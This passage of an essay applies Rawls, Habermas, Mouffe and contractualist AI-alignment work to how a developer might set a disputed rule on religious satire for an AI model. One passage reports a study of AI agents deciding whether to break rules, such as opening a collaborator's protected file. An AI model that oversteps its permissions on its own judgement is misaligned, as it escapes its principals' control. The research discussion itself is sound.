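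In a 1995 exchange with Rawls, Habermas doubted that an overlapping consensus could justify the principles it supports. If each citizen checks the principles only against her own beliefs, he objected, their agreement may show that the principles are stable without showing that they deserve acceptance. Rawls did ask citizens to argue about basic political questions in terms that others could accept, but he left the deeper justification to each citizen's own convictions.

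A more damaging objection is that the word "reasonable" excludes dissenters by definition. If anyone who rejects the principles counts as unreasonable, all reasonable people will agree, whatever the principles are. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman made a version of this criticism, and Rawls left himself open to it by writing that society has to keep unreasonable doctrines in check "like war and disease". A developer in region A could easily abuse the idea by declaring most people in region C unreasonable and announcing a consensus among everyone else.

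Part of the answer is that Rawls's test concerns what people are willing to offer others, so nobody fails it just by opposing satire. Some people in region A would fail it, such as a comedian who defends jokes about C's prophet but wants the law to protect his own country's war dead from ridicule. Jonathan Quong, who defends Rawls, adds that unreasonable citizens keep their ordinary rights even though their objections don't count against the principles.

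These replies answer the charge of circularity, but they offer nothing to someone who denies that people are free and equal, so the bootstrapping problem returns. But dropping the restriction would be worse. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which presents a way of learning a model's principles from human reasons and values, evaluates the resulting constitutions for fairness and consensus. It adopts Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone under its authority. Taken literally, this requirement would let one fanatic veto any constitution.

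### A truce kept from interest

Rawls contrasted his overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, such as the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both sides thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only while neither could win. If either side had become dominant, it would have had no reason to continue tolerating the other.

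In the satire case, a truce is easy to imagine. The developer doesn't want to lose 200 million users in region C, and C's government doesn't want to lose the assistant, so the assistant writes the satire in A but declines to in C. Nobody has to accept anyone else's principles or pass a test of reasonableness. If the reports are right, the negotiations over a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates look more like a truce than a consensus.

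The terms of a truce depend on who can make trouble for the developer. A religious minority scattered across all three regions gets nothing because no government bargains for it, and the 10% in region C who want the satire get nothing either. If a rival assistant took half of region C's market, the developer would have less to lose there and might reopen the terms. A truce gives the weaker party a reason to comply for now, but not a reason to accept that the decision was properly made.

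The British political philosopher John Gray thinks philosophers undervalue such truces. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he argues that there are many incompatible ways of living well, that liberalism is only one of them, and that peaceful coexistence is worth having without any agreement on principles of justice. Rawls himself allowed that a truce can turn into something better, since people who tolerate their neighbours out of prudence may come to value toleration for its own sake. That seems more likely if the truce requires the two sides to deal with each other. If each side gets the chatbot it wanted and never sees the other's, neither has much occasion to change its mind.

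### Rulings without a theory

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, noticed that people often agree on cases when they can't agree on principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes judges who hold different moral theories, or none, and still agree that a particular party should win. They give a narrow reason for the ruling and stay silent about deeper principles. Sunstein thinks this silence is often a virtue, because the court doesn't tell the losers that their deepest convictions are false, and a later court can more easily change course.

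A developer could try this by putting specific requests to a panel from all three regions:

- Translate an eighteenth-century satire of the prophet for a history class.
- Write fifty insulting jokes to post on a temple's memorial page.
- Write a sketch in which the prophet comes back and can't work a parking machine.

The panel would probably allow the translation. A believer might say that students should know what critics of the faith have written, while a satirist might object to any censorship. They would probably refuse the fifty jokes, again for different reasons. They would then argue about the parking machine, but they would already have agreed on two rulings.

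Training on preference data looks similar, because the raters also give verdicts without a theory. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, compare it to reasoning from precedent, in which the model looks for the judged case most like the new one. But outvoted raters have not agreed to anything. A court also publishes its narrow reason, which helps later judges decide whether a new case is really similar. A model trained on verdicts without reasons might pick up the wrong similarity and conclude, for example, that old jokes are acceptable and new ones aren't.

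The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued similarly against Sunstein that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so deciding which likenesses matter takes a theory. The parking-machine sketch is like the translation in that nobody is trying to hurt a particular person, but like the insults in that it is new mockery of the prophet. Judges often need only as much theory as the case requires, as Sunstein could reply, but this does not help when the members of the panel disagree about that theory.

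### Agreement about the disagreement

The deliberative democracy scholars Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed meta-consensus, in which participants may still disagree about what to do, provided they recognise a common set of considerations. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) presents the idea as a response to critics of consensus as a goal. Meta-consensus takes three forms.

Normative meta-consensus is agreement on which values are legitimate. The satirist accepts that reverence deserves weight, and the believer accepts that freedom to criticise the clergy does too, although they rank the two in opposite orders. Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement on which beliefs are credible and relevant. They might both accept that satire sometimes provokes violence and that few users see it without asking for it, but disagree about how great the danger is. Preference meta-consensus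 is agreement on which options are acceptable to consider.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also extend preference meta-consensus to how the options relate to each other, which is relevant to Arrow's theorem. Suppose an assistant could follow one of three rules on satire: write it for anyone who asks, write it only for users who have switched it on, or never write it.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
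|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Anyone | Switch | Never |
| 25% | Switch | Never | Anyone |
| 35% | Never | Anyone | Switch |

In two-way votes, "anyone" beats "switch" by 75 to 25, "switch" beats "never" by 65 to 35, and "never" beats "anyone" by 60 to 40. Every rule loses to another, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. This happens because the 35% who prefer "never" to "switch" find a menu setting for mocking their faith more insulting than a tool that will mock anything.

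Suppose discussion persuades them to see the three rules as a scale from permissive to restrictive, with the switch as a halfway point. They still prefer "never", but their second choice becomes "switch", which now beats "anyone" by 60 to 40 and "never" by 65 to 35. The cycle disappears without anyone changing their first choice. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority votes can't cycle whenever everyone places the options along the same line and likes each one less the further it is from their favourite.

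The Deliberative Reason Index, which Niemeyer and Francesco Veri published in 2022, uses a survey of participants' considerations and preferences before and after a discussion. It measures whether people who agree about the considerations agree to a similar extent about the options. Two people can disagree sharply about both and still be consistent with each other, so a group can score well without converging. Flechtner notes that the survey statements take a lot of work to write and that there is no standard method for writing them, which makes scores hard to compare.

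Unlike the pooled vote, meta-consensus gives the losers in region C the winners' acknowledgement that reverence was a good reason for the losing side. But it doesn't choose a rule, and it is still demanding. A believer who regards mockery of the prophet as evil will not call it a legitimate option, and an atheist may refuse to call reverence for a myth a legitimate value. Someone then has to decide whether the discussion can go on without them, which is the same difficulty that the term "reasonable" raised.

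### Fair principles for a model

Schuster and Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional training all fail where people reasonably disagree, because none of them adequately justifies a controversial output as correct or gives it enough political legitimacy. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had proposed in 2020 that developers look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair, and described three ways to find them.

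One possible agreement is a global overlapping consensus, which Gabriel looks for in human rights. People have found justifications for these rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. He thinks it would not be enough to let each society's own idea of justice govern the AI used there, because some societies support oppressive practices, decent societies still come into conflict over what is right, and a global technology is hard to divide into national versions. But within human rights, the duties not to harm people have wide support but give little guidance, while the duties to provide for them give more guidance and have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

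Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 codes of AI ethics published by companies and governments, and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the largest share of the codes came from industry, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little part in writing them. People who agree on fairness may also mean different things by it. Some apply it only to how a system treats people, while others also apply it to who benefits from the technology. Gabriel, who discusses the review, concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

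In the satire case, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects both freedom of expression and freedom of religion, so each side has an article to cite. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that applying principles takes judgement, but that this judgement need not be arbitrary, because people can examine how someone interpreted a principle in a particular situation. That is a fair reply to the objection that thin principles are useless. Human rights law has bodies that interpret it, such as the UN Human Rights Committee, which held in 2011 that most blasphemy laws are incompatible with the main treaty on civil and political rights. But many people in region C would deny that the committee has the authority to settle this, and its view concerns what states may prohibit, so a company is still free to decline.

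Gabriel's second route is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He is less sure that they would insist on human control or on priority for the worst-off. In the case of satire, a cautious chooser would ask which position is worst. She might turn out to be a believer whose only assistant mocks what she worships, or a dissident in region C whose only assistant protects the clergy. To compare these positions, she has to decide how bad desecration is, which depends on beliefs the veil hides from her. McCarthy raised this problem for Habermas, and not knowing one's own beliefs makes it worse.

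The third route is social choice, which either combines people's views continuously or has them discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel sees more promise in discussion and voting because a vote can show that people have actually endorsed a principle. He thinks this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way that a good argument alone does not. He suggests combining the routes.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later made fairness part of the definition of alignment. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), they argue that developers should align a model with the principles that a fair process produces. They reject two common alternatives, that a model should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties have a stake, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people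 it affects. Like Habermas's principles, their account gives the believer in region C a claim to a justification even if she never opens the app. How much weight her claim deserves depends on the process, so the dispute becomes one about the process.

### Contracts for many systems

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption that one set of principles has to serve everyone. It proposes many AI systems, each following standards that its stakeholders negotiate for its particular role. This approach is contractualist, meaning that it justifies rules by the agreement of the people who will live with them. A school tutor and a tool for comedy writers could have different rules on satire, and neither set of rules would need everyone's approval.

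Contractualists disagree about what makes an agreement fair. In one tradition, an agreement is fair if everybody gains compared with a fair starting position, which makes it close to a modus vivendi with conditions attached. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer another tradition, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an agreement is fair if nobody could reasonably reject its terms. They illustrate it with copyright. Even if most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, the stories' writers might deserve a veto, because respect for persons means taking their claims seriously. A believer could ask for a similar veto over satire of her prophet. The satirist would answer that a prophet, unlike a copyrighted story, has no owner.

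Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that parties who can't agree can often run separate systems. Failure to agree becomes dangerous only when one party's system seriously harms others. This doesn't settle the main question about satire, because the comedy tool needs region C's agreement only if offence at what strangers read counts as harm.

Levine and colleagues offer a way to calculate what people would agree to. They describe an ideal agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the arrangement *x* with the largest product of everyone's gains,

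Δ*u*₁(*x*) · Δ*u*₂(*x*) · … · Δ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is how much person *i* gains compared with having no agreement. Some invented numbers show how this differs from adding up benefits. Here the gains are relative to having no shared assistant at all.

| Rule | Satirists' gain | Believers' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write for anyone who asks | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Write for users who switch it on | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
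| Never write | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The satirists' preferred option has the highest sum, but the compromise has the highest product, because a product is small when anyone is left with almost nothing. Comparing products also doesn't require a common scale for offence and amusement. If the believers insist that each of their units is worth ten, all three products grow tenfold and stay in the same order, whereas the order of the sums would reverse.

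However, the calculation needs a starting point. If the assistant already writes satire for anyone, the satirists would lose 3 from the switch and 7 from a ban, so they would agree to neither. The formula can't determine which starting point is fair, because that is a moral question. It also can't represent a believer who says that no benefit would compensate her for sacrilege.

Calculating an ideal agreement for every request would take far too many resources, so Levine and colleagues propose less demanding substitutes, an approach they call resource-rational contractualism. A model could bring in real people, simulate their negotiation, predict what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or apply a rule that earlier bargaining produced. It should use the method with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the resources used. Subtracting this penalty gives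 up the advantage about scales, because a tenfold larger product now justifies more computation.

Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea on 240 cases in which an AI agent considers breaking a rule, for example by opening a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator who can't be reached. In half of the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on those cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first kept most of that accuracy with less computation. But the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard, and their negotiation prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit. The results therefore show that models can apply the standard when everyone can gain, but not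 what a model would do about satire, where one side may have to lose.

### Whether an imagined contract binds anyone

Dworkin objected to Rawls in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a man would have sold his car for a fair price last week but nobody asked him, he has not sold it, and nobody may take it. Similarly, a developer that simulates the consent of 200 million people has not obtained their consent.

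Rawls's defenders reply that the imagined agreement is a way of setting out reasons and was never supposed to bind anyone by itself. If the reasons are good, people should accept the principle whether or not they actually agreed to it. This reply works for Rawls, who published his reasons so that readers could dispute them, but it works less well for a simulation inside a model unless the developer shows people the reasoning and lets them answer it. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest centring resource-rational contractualism on impartial deliberation, which would at least bring it closer to the reasoning Rawls had in mind.

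Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a more practical defence. Real agreements never cover every case, so someone has to work out what the parties would have wanted, and simulation takes much less effort than calling everyone back. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party to which all the neighbours have agreed. An AI system with information about this agreement and the ban's purpose could justify an exception. The example is persuasive largely because the neighbours actually agreed. If the system had only predicted their consent, a neighbour with a migraine could fairly complain that nobody had asked her.

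Simulation is therefore easier to defend as a way to fill gaps in a rule people have accepted than as a substitute for their acceptance. Levine and colleagues themselves regard actual bargaining as especially important for new situations with many parties that need a definite agreement, and satire across three regions is such a situation. A simulated negotiation could still help the developer draft a proposal. If the simulated believers accept the switch and the real ones reject it, the developer should conclude that its simulation was wrong.

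## Agonistic pluralism and consensus as provisional

Every kind of agreement considered so far excludes some people, such as those Rawls called unreasonable. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, Mouffe (2000) argues that a better definition of agreement would not solve this, because reaching any agreement involves excluding someone. She concludes that a consensus is always temporary and reflects which side is currently dominant.

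The word "agonistic" comes from the Greek *agōn*, a contest or struggle. According to *Introduction to "Law and Agonistic Politics"* (Schaap, 2009), the idea reached English-speaking political theory through nineteenth-century Germany, and Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault used it, influenced by Friedrich Nietzsche and Jacob Burckhardt. Athletes at the ancient games wanted to beat one another but also wanted the games to continue, and Mouffe hopes political opponents will have a similar attitude.

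She doesn't defend the pooled vote, because she thinks, like Habermas and Rawls, that politics is more than counting preferences. They would add better reasoning, while she would add passion and people's attachment to groups.

### Power, exclusion and rival readings

Her argument has three premises: power helps create every social order, every agreement excludes someone, and people share the principles of liberty and equality but interpret them in conflicting ways that can't be ranked by reason. If all three are true, an agreement holds because one interpretation currently prevails, not because it has the best argument behind it.

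The first premise comes from *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which Mouffe wrote with the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau. They held that power shapes what the groups in a society are, as well as how those groups treat each other. In the satire case, the developer created "region C" when it divided its market. If it had sorted its users by religion instead, the believers in A and C might have formed one bloc, and C's dissenters would have belonged with the satirists. Laclau and Mouffe use the word "hegemony" for dominance so well established that people take one side's view for everybody's, or for the way things are. If a developer files jokes about prophets under "creative writing", or under "hateful content", a disputed judgement starts to look like a fact about the jokes.

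Mouffe concludes that democrats should stop trying to remove power from public argument, as Habermas's ideal requires, and should ask which forms of power are compatible with democratic values. She also denies that power and legitimacy are wholly separate. Power succeeds partly because some people recognise it as legitimate, and since legitimacy has no foundation outside politics, it depends on some power having succeeded. She adds that not all power is legitimate, but this account doesn't identify which power is. The developer's success in imposing a rule gives region C no reason to accept the rule as legitimate. Any such reason would have to come from how the winners treat the losers, and her theory is more helpful about that.

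Mouffe supports the second premise with an idea from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, that a group can define "we" only by contrast with a "they". Most such contrasts are harmless. She told Oppelt (2014), in *Thinking the World Politically*, that Catholics and Muslims may simply be different until one side comes to see the other as a threat to its existence. She argues that agreements also depend on exclusion, because whoever ends a discussion chooses one possibility and shuts out the others, along with the people who wanted them.

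This premise conflates two kinds of exclusion. Any rule excludes alternatives, even a rule that everyone is glad to have. The claim that any rule excludes people who could not accept it, whatever anyone told them, is much stronger. The rule against helping someone torment a believer with jokes excludes only the tormentor, and few people would consider that a flaw in the rule. Mouffe needs her third premise to show that the more contentious rules must also exclude people.

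In *The Democratic Paradox*, Mouffe (2000) describes liberal democracy as a combination of two traditions that came together historically but have no logical connection. The liberal tradition values individual liberty, human rights and the rule of law. The democratic tradition values equality and rule by the people, which requires defining who belongs to the people, whereas human rights apply to everyone. The traditions can conflict, because majorities can vote to abolish rights and rights can restrict what majorities do. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought this contradiction doomed liberal democracy. Mouffe agrees that the two traditions can't be fully reconciled, but she thinks each usefully limits the other. The limits that human rights set on majorities depend on how people interpret those rights at the time, so people may challenge where the limits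 lie, but not whether there should be any.

The satirist and the believer may both sincerely support liberty and equality, but he thinks these principles allow mocking anyone, while she thinks they protect people from ridicule. They may also disagree about whom the principles protect, since she wants to include people who never use the app.

Mouffe uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to explain why argument won't settle this. Wittgenstein pointed out that people who agree on a word's definition must also agree in how they use it, and that agreement in use comes from living in similar ways. Mouffe concludes that no procedure is neutral. A debate in which everyone must give reasons suits some ways of life better than others. When two ways of life conflict, the reasons eventually run out and only persuasion is left. She compares changing sides to a conversion, as Thomas Kuhn did when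 describing how scientists accept a new paradigm. Habermas sees people's particular attachments as obstacles to an ideal discussion, but Mouffe thinks people can communicate only because they have such attachments, so a discussion without them is impossible even in theory.

The whole argument depends on this third premise, and it has the least support. Many disputes have outlasted every argument so far, but that doesn't show that no argument could ever end them. Mouffe told Oppelt that the premise is a philosophical postulate, and that she would never try to prove her view right and Habermas's wrong. She would defend it by what it helps people understand, such as the rise of right-wing populism. That is a fair way to defend a postulate, but it invites comparison with other explanations of conflict. *Understanding democratic conflicts* (2024) compares her theory with sociological work on conflict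 and finds that she bases a theory of democracy on conflict without convincingly explaining how conflicts work.

A developer needs only the weaker premise that people will go on disagreeing about satire for as long as any version of the rulebook is in force. Whether they would still disagree after an infinitely long discussion does not affect how the developer should treat the losing side this year.

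### What adversaries must share

If conflict can't be removed, the form it takes matters a great deal. In Mouffe's terms, antagonism is a struggle between enemies, who deny each other's right to take part and want to get rid of each other, while agonism is a struggle between adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but don't question the right to defend them. She thinks democratic politics should aim to turn antagonism into agonism, but that an adversary can always become an enemy again.

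Adversaries have to share three things:

- They are committed to liberty and equality for all as the principles of their political community, though they may interpret them differently.
- They recognise each other's right to fight for their own interpretation.
- They accept the democratic procedures under which they compete, a condition Mouffe states in *On the Political* (2005).

In Mouffe's agonistic pluralism, opponents share political principles but dispute what those principles mean, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". They need not share a religion or an idea of the good life, admire each other's opinions, or be open to persuasion. In his overlapping consensus, Rawls expected people to disagree about the reasons for their political principles, whereas Mouffe expects them to disagree about the principles' content as well.

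She also thinks that people become loyal to democracy by identifying with one side in it, and that arguments for democracy do little to make them loyal. They therefore need sides that differ. When the main parties offer nearly the same policies, she told Oppelt, voting is like choosing between Pepsi and Coca-Cola. Mouffe warns that people who lose interest in such a choice may put their passions into religious or ethnic identities, where compromise is harder. A developer that asked region C whether the assistant's jokes about the prophet should be "gentle" or "very gentle" would also be offering a choice between nearly identical options.

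Mouffe thinks some differences shouldn't be welcomed because they consist in one group's power over another, and a theory that celebrates every difference gives no grounds for objecting to them. She thinks there have to be limits on who takes part, and that those who set the limits should admit they have made a political decision. In her view, Rawls and Habermas disguise such decisions as requirements of reason or morality.

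### Other reasons to value challenge

Agonists value contest for different reasons. Paxton, who has written a book on how institutions could put agonist ideas into practice, thinks that Mouffe mainly wants people to engage in democracy, and that William Connolly and James Tully mainly want people in conflict to respect and understand each other.

In *Identity\Difference* (1991), the American political theorist Connolly argues that people define themselves against others, and are then tempted to treat those others as evil in order to feel sure of themselves. He recommends "agonistic respect", in which each side keeps contesting the other's deepest beliefs but admits that its own look contestable from outside. The believer in region C could stay certain about the prophet as long as she accepted that a decent person might not share her certainty, and the satirist would have to accept the same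 about his confidence that nothing is sacred.

Mouffe acknowledges that she and Connolly agree on a lot, but she complained to Oppelt that Connolly doesn't address the limits of agonistic respect. This is a little unfair, because in *Pluralism* (2005) he calls for a determined defence against movements that try to end pluralism. But he relies more than she does on people's willingness to change their attitude. A developer can't write that willingness into a rulebook, though it can train a model to describe each side's position in words that side would recognise.

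Bonnie Honig is more suspicious of settlements. In *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics* (1993), she argues that every settlement leaves "remainders", people or parts of people's lives that don't fit its categories. Theorists who believe they have found the right institutions tend to stop looking for remainders or blame them for not fitting. If the satire rule told the assistant to respect "each region's religion", for example, it would have no category for a person in C who had left that religion. Honig wants people to keep reopening the question. In the interview with Oppelt, Mouffe objects that challenging the existing order is only half of politics, because people also have to build a replacement.

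Tully, a Canadian philosopher, sees a constitution as a long series of negotiations between cultures. The central example in *Strange Multiplicity* (1995) is the Indigenous peoples of North America, who made treaties with European powers as nations and later found that constitutional law treated them as minorities within a single people. Tully proposes that the negotiators recognise each other, decide by consent, and let each culture's ways continue unless its members agree to change them. They must also be free to speak in their own terms and to dispute the procedure. Region C would then join the talks as a party with its own way of discussing sacred things, whereas the pooled vote treated it as a fifth of the electorate. But it is hard to decide who speaks for C. If its clergy do, the 10% who want the satire may have less say than they had in the vote.

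Tully expects negotiators to reach agreements, though never permanent ones, so he is closer to Habermas than Mouffe is. Honig and Connolly differ from Mouffe in a less obvious way. She suspects they leave open the possibility that politics could one day match ethics perfectly, which she thinks will never happen.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit also treats challenge as central, but he isn't an agonist. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere with your choices as they please, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still not free, since the master could change his mind. On this view, a developer that gave region C the rule it wanted would still dominate C if the developer could withdraw the rule at will and nobody could hold it to account.

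Pettit's remedy is contestatory democracy. In his metaphor, people author the laws through elections and edit them through contestation. To contest decisions, they need to be given reasons they can dispute, a channel for complaints and an impartial body to hear those complaints. This doesn't require permanent conflict, since people who agreed about everything would still want protection against whoever held power over them. Pettit also wants to keep some decisions away from popular passion, which Mouffe wants to mobilise.

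A complaint about satire shows how Pettit and Mouffe differ. Suppose the assistant mocks C's prophet but declines to mock A's war dead. A believer who takes this to Pettit's impartial body should win, because the developer has favoured one group's feelings for no reason it could defend in public. But if the assistant mocks both and she complains because she thinks nobody should mock prophets, the body could hear her fairly and dismiss the complaint, which would satisfy Pettit's requirements. Mouffe would expect her to keep fighting the rule and would not see that as a fault in the system.

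### Whether conflict presupposes argument

In *Integrating Agonism with Deliberation*, Knops (2012) defends an objection he first made in 2007, that Mouffe gives everybody reasons to accept that reasons can't bring everybody to agree. Knops calls this a performative contradiction, the same mistake Apel accused the moral sceptic of making.

The charge has some force, because Mouffe does argue for her view, unlike the censor who bans a joke without explanation. But it assumes Habermas's view of what arguing commits her to. A person can give others her best reasons without assuming that everyone could in principle be convinced, and Mouffe's admission that her starting point can't be proved suggests that she doesn't assume this. Her critics have a stronger case against her claim that a rational consensus "cannot exist", which goes beyond offering a way to look at politics.

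Knops reports a reply from Fuat Gürsözlü, who defends Mouffe differently. Gürsözlü says that she presents agonism as one more hegemonic project, so she can rely on shared values within it without claiming that they hold for everyone. Knops answers that if some agreements are less partial than others, we must at least be able to conceive of one that is not partial at all. That doesn't follow, because the least partial agreement available may still leave someone out, just as the shortest person in a room still has some height.

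A better argument from Knops is that a critic who calls a consensus hegemonic has to compare the views involved, because she must show that one side has passed off its view as everyone's. Suppose the developer expects believers to be unbothered by the sketch about the prophet and the parking machine, but they are appalled. Their reaction shows that the developer misunderstood them. To explain the mistake, the developer needs a description that covers both outlooks, and the purpose of deliberation is to work one out together. Knops would therefore treat Mouffe's suspicion of any actual consensus as a working assumption that evidence could overturn. An agonist can reply that somebody has to write the wider description too, and that its vocabulary may again favour one side.

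Eva Erman argues in *What Is Wrong with Agonistic Pluralism?* (2009) that conflict depends on deliberation. Two people are in conflict over something only if each understands the other as making a claim about it, which requires communication. This seems right, and Mouffe already grants that adversaries have common ground. But people can understand each other's claims and still be unable to agree about them. The satirist and the believer both understand that they are fighting over the prophet, even though they can't agree whether the harm is desecration or hurt feelings.

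### Inflaming a divided society

Dryzek objects to Mouffe's approach on practical grounds. In *Deliberative Democracy in Divided Societies* (2005), he considers places where one group's identity depends on denying another's. He thinks the passionate contest Mouffe favors is likely to harden such identities, and he finds little in her work to explain how enemies would become adversaries. He prefers discussion that focuses on specific needs and takes place at some distance from the moment of decision, so that control of the state doesn't depend on winning the argument.

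White (2022), in *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, has a similar worry. He calls Mouffe's agonism "imperializing" because the relation between friend and enemy can override any appeal to democratic values, and he contrasts it with a "tempered" agonism.

Tweets offer some evidence of how people oppose each other when nobody requires them to be adversaries. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used a language model to classify more than 17 million tweets from German trending topics between 2021 and 2023. About a third contained antagonising rhetoric, which treats opponents as enemies or demeans them. The share was lower in a random sample of German tweets. Within political camps, influential accounts retweeted antagonising and merely critical tweets up to twice as often as tweets that opposed nobody.

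Dryzek could cite this as a warning against contest without rules, and Mouffe could answer that it shows the antagonism that arises when agonism lacks proper channels. The study doesn't show which of them is right, because it didn't compare different institutions. It does show that Mouffe's distinction between agonism and antagonism would be hard to enforce. The two researchers labelled 1,000 tweets by hand and at first disagreed about 256 of them. They also counted personal insults as antagonising, whereas Mouffe would allow heated argument between people who accept each other's right to take part.

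In *Agonism in Divided Societies* (2006), Schaap replied to Dryzek's side of the debate. He argues that people who make consensus the goal assume the two sides already form a community, when that may be what they are disputing. This argument fits the three regions, which share little besides a product. But it is a better answer to the charge that agonism is the wrong ideal than to the charge that it is dangerous.

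### Who decides, and who stays outside

Agonism contains no rule for reaching a decision. Mouffe told Oppelt that her model is a way to analyse democracy and has no political programme of its own, and that democracy cannot exist without representation. She criticised Spanish protesters for refusing to deal with parties, because their campaign for abstention helped the right win an absolute majority. She accepts that parties and elections should decide, but wants participants to understand the result differently.

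That is a reasonable answer for the citizens of a state, but users of an assistant have no parliament or parties, so someone would have to create the institutions that Mouffe takes for granted. In *Institutionalizing Agonistic Democracy* (2011), Ed Wingenbach argued that the most suitable institutions for agonism come from a version of Rawls's political liberalism, which suggests that agonistic theory does little to determine which institutions to create.

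Agonistic pluralism also excludes some people. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe writes that the category of enemy still applies to those who reject the conflictual consensus, and that they can't be part of the agonistic struggle. Her position closely resembles Rawls's exclusion of the unreasonable, with the main difference that she wants those who decide whom to exclude to take responsibility for the decision. A developer that tells a man he is unreasonable dismisses him as a judge of the matter, whereas he and his allies can at least dispute the decision if the developer says it chose to exclude people who want to silence others. But Mouffe says little about what else he is owed, and an agonist would do well to borrow Jonathan Quong's view that such people keep their ordinary rights.

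Relying on shared principles is also difficult when the dispute crosses borders. Mouffe doesn't believe that the whole world should adopt Western liberal democracy, and in *Agonistics* (2013) she argues for a world with several centres of power. If region C has a different political tradition, its believers and A's satirists may not share a commitment to liberty and equality, and so may not be adversaries in her sense. A developer could require only that each side be allowed to argue for its rule and that neither threaten the other. Those terms would be enough to hold a contest, but some people in C would reject even them.

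### After the satire rule is set

Suppose the developer follows the pooled vote, and the assistant writes the satire for anyone who asks. Most of the 480 million people who voted against permission live in A and B, the two regions that voted for it. The result would be reversed if about 4% of supporters, slightly more than 20 million people, changed their minds. On Mouffe's account, the opponents should organise across the regions and try to win those supporters over. A believer has better prospects if she sees herself as one of 480 million opponents rather than as part of an outvoted region.

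An agonist would say that the developer owes the opponents an honest account of its decision. Mouffe writes that whoever closes a deliberation should never escape responsibility by appealing to general rules. "Our policy permits creative writing" is such an appeal. The developer should say that it chose to permit the satire, that it could have chosen otherwise, and who made the choice. It should also treat the opponents as adversaries, not as extremists merely because they want a different rule, although it may exclude people who threaten satirists.

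Above all, the rule has to be a provisional settlement. It applies for now, but its opponents must have a recognised way to reopen it. They need to know when they can do so, who will decide and what would change the result. They also need a choice between rules that really differ, including a ban. They are not owed a ban, a veto or an exemption while the rule stands. Nor are they owed a proof that the satirists are right, because Mouffe thinks no such proof exists.

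If the opponents won the next round, the satirists would be owed the same things. The dissenters in C would find them harder to use, because a right to campaign for satire is little use to someone who can't safely admit to wanting it. A developer would have to let them object anonymously or through others, which fits poorly with Mouffe's picture of groups confronting each other openly.

Mouffe's account is least helpful for judging the campaign itself. Shifting 20 million votes is what the manipulators Seth Baum warned about would attempt. Habermas can object to a deceitful campaign because it breaks the rule of sincerity. Mouffe describes a change of side as a conversion and wants politics to mobilise passions, so she has less to say about which conversions are legitimate. She could rule out campaigns that deny the other side's right to take part, but a campaign can be dishonest without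 doing that.

The developer must also decide how long the rule stands before opponents can reopen it. If they could do so every week, satirists and believers could never rely on the rule, and the better-funded side might win by exhausting the other. If they had to wait ten years, the promise of revision would mean little to people who use the assistant every day. Mouffe calls compromises temporary respites in a continuing confrontation, but she doesn't say how long a respite should be.

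## Whether the two accounts really conflict

Habermas and Mouffe agree more than they seem to. Habermas thinks any agreement may turn out to be mistaken and has to stay open to objections, and Mouffe thinks opponents have to share some principles. A developer that followed either of them would publish its satire rule, listen to complaints and let people reopen the question, so it may seem that the developer doesn't need to choose between them.

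### The case for merging them

Knops argues that the two accounts belong together. He thinks that if Mouffe gives up her claim that rational consensus is impossible in principle, agonism describes the first stage of a longer process, in which people disagree, work out a shared description of the dispute, and act on it until someone objects again. Her "contingency", the fact that any settlement can be undone, corresponds to Habermas's idea of fallibility, and her contestation corresponds to his right to question any assertion. Knops also includes passion, because people who have long been ignored may state their objection angrily before they can put it in terms the other side understands.

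Knops adds that people who aim for full consensus will be more alert to exclusion. A developer that wanted only an orderly contest could be satisfied once the believers in region C had a way to protest, but one that wanted a rule everyone could accept would have to consider its work unfinished while anyone still objected.

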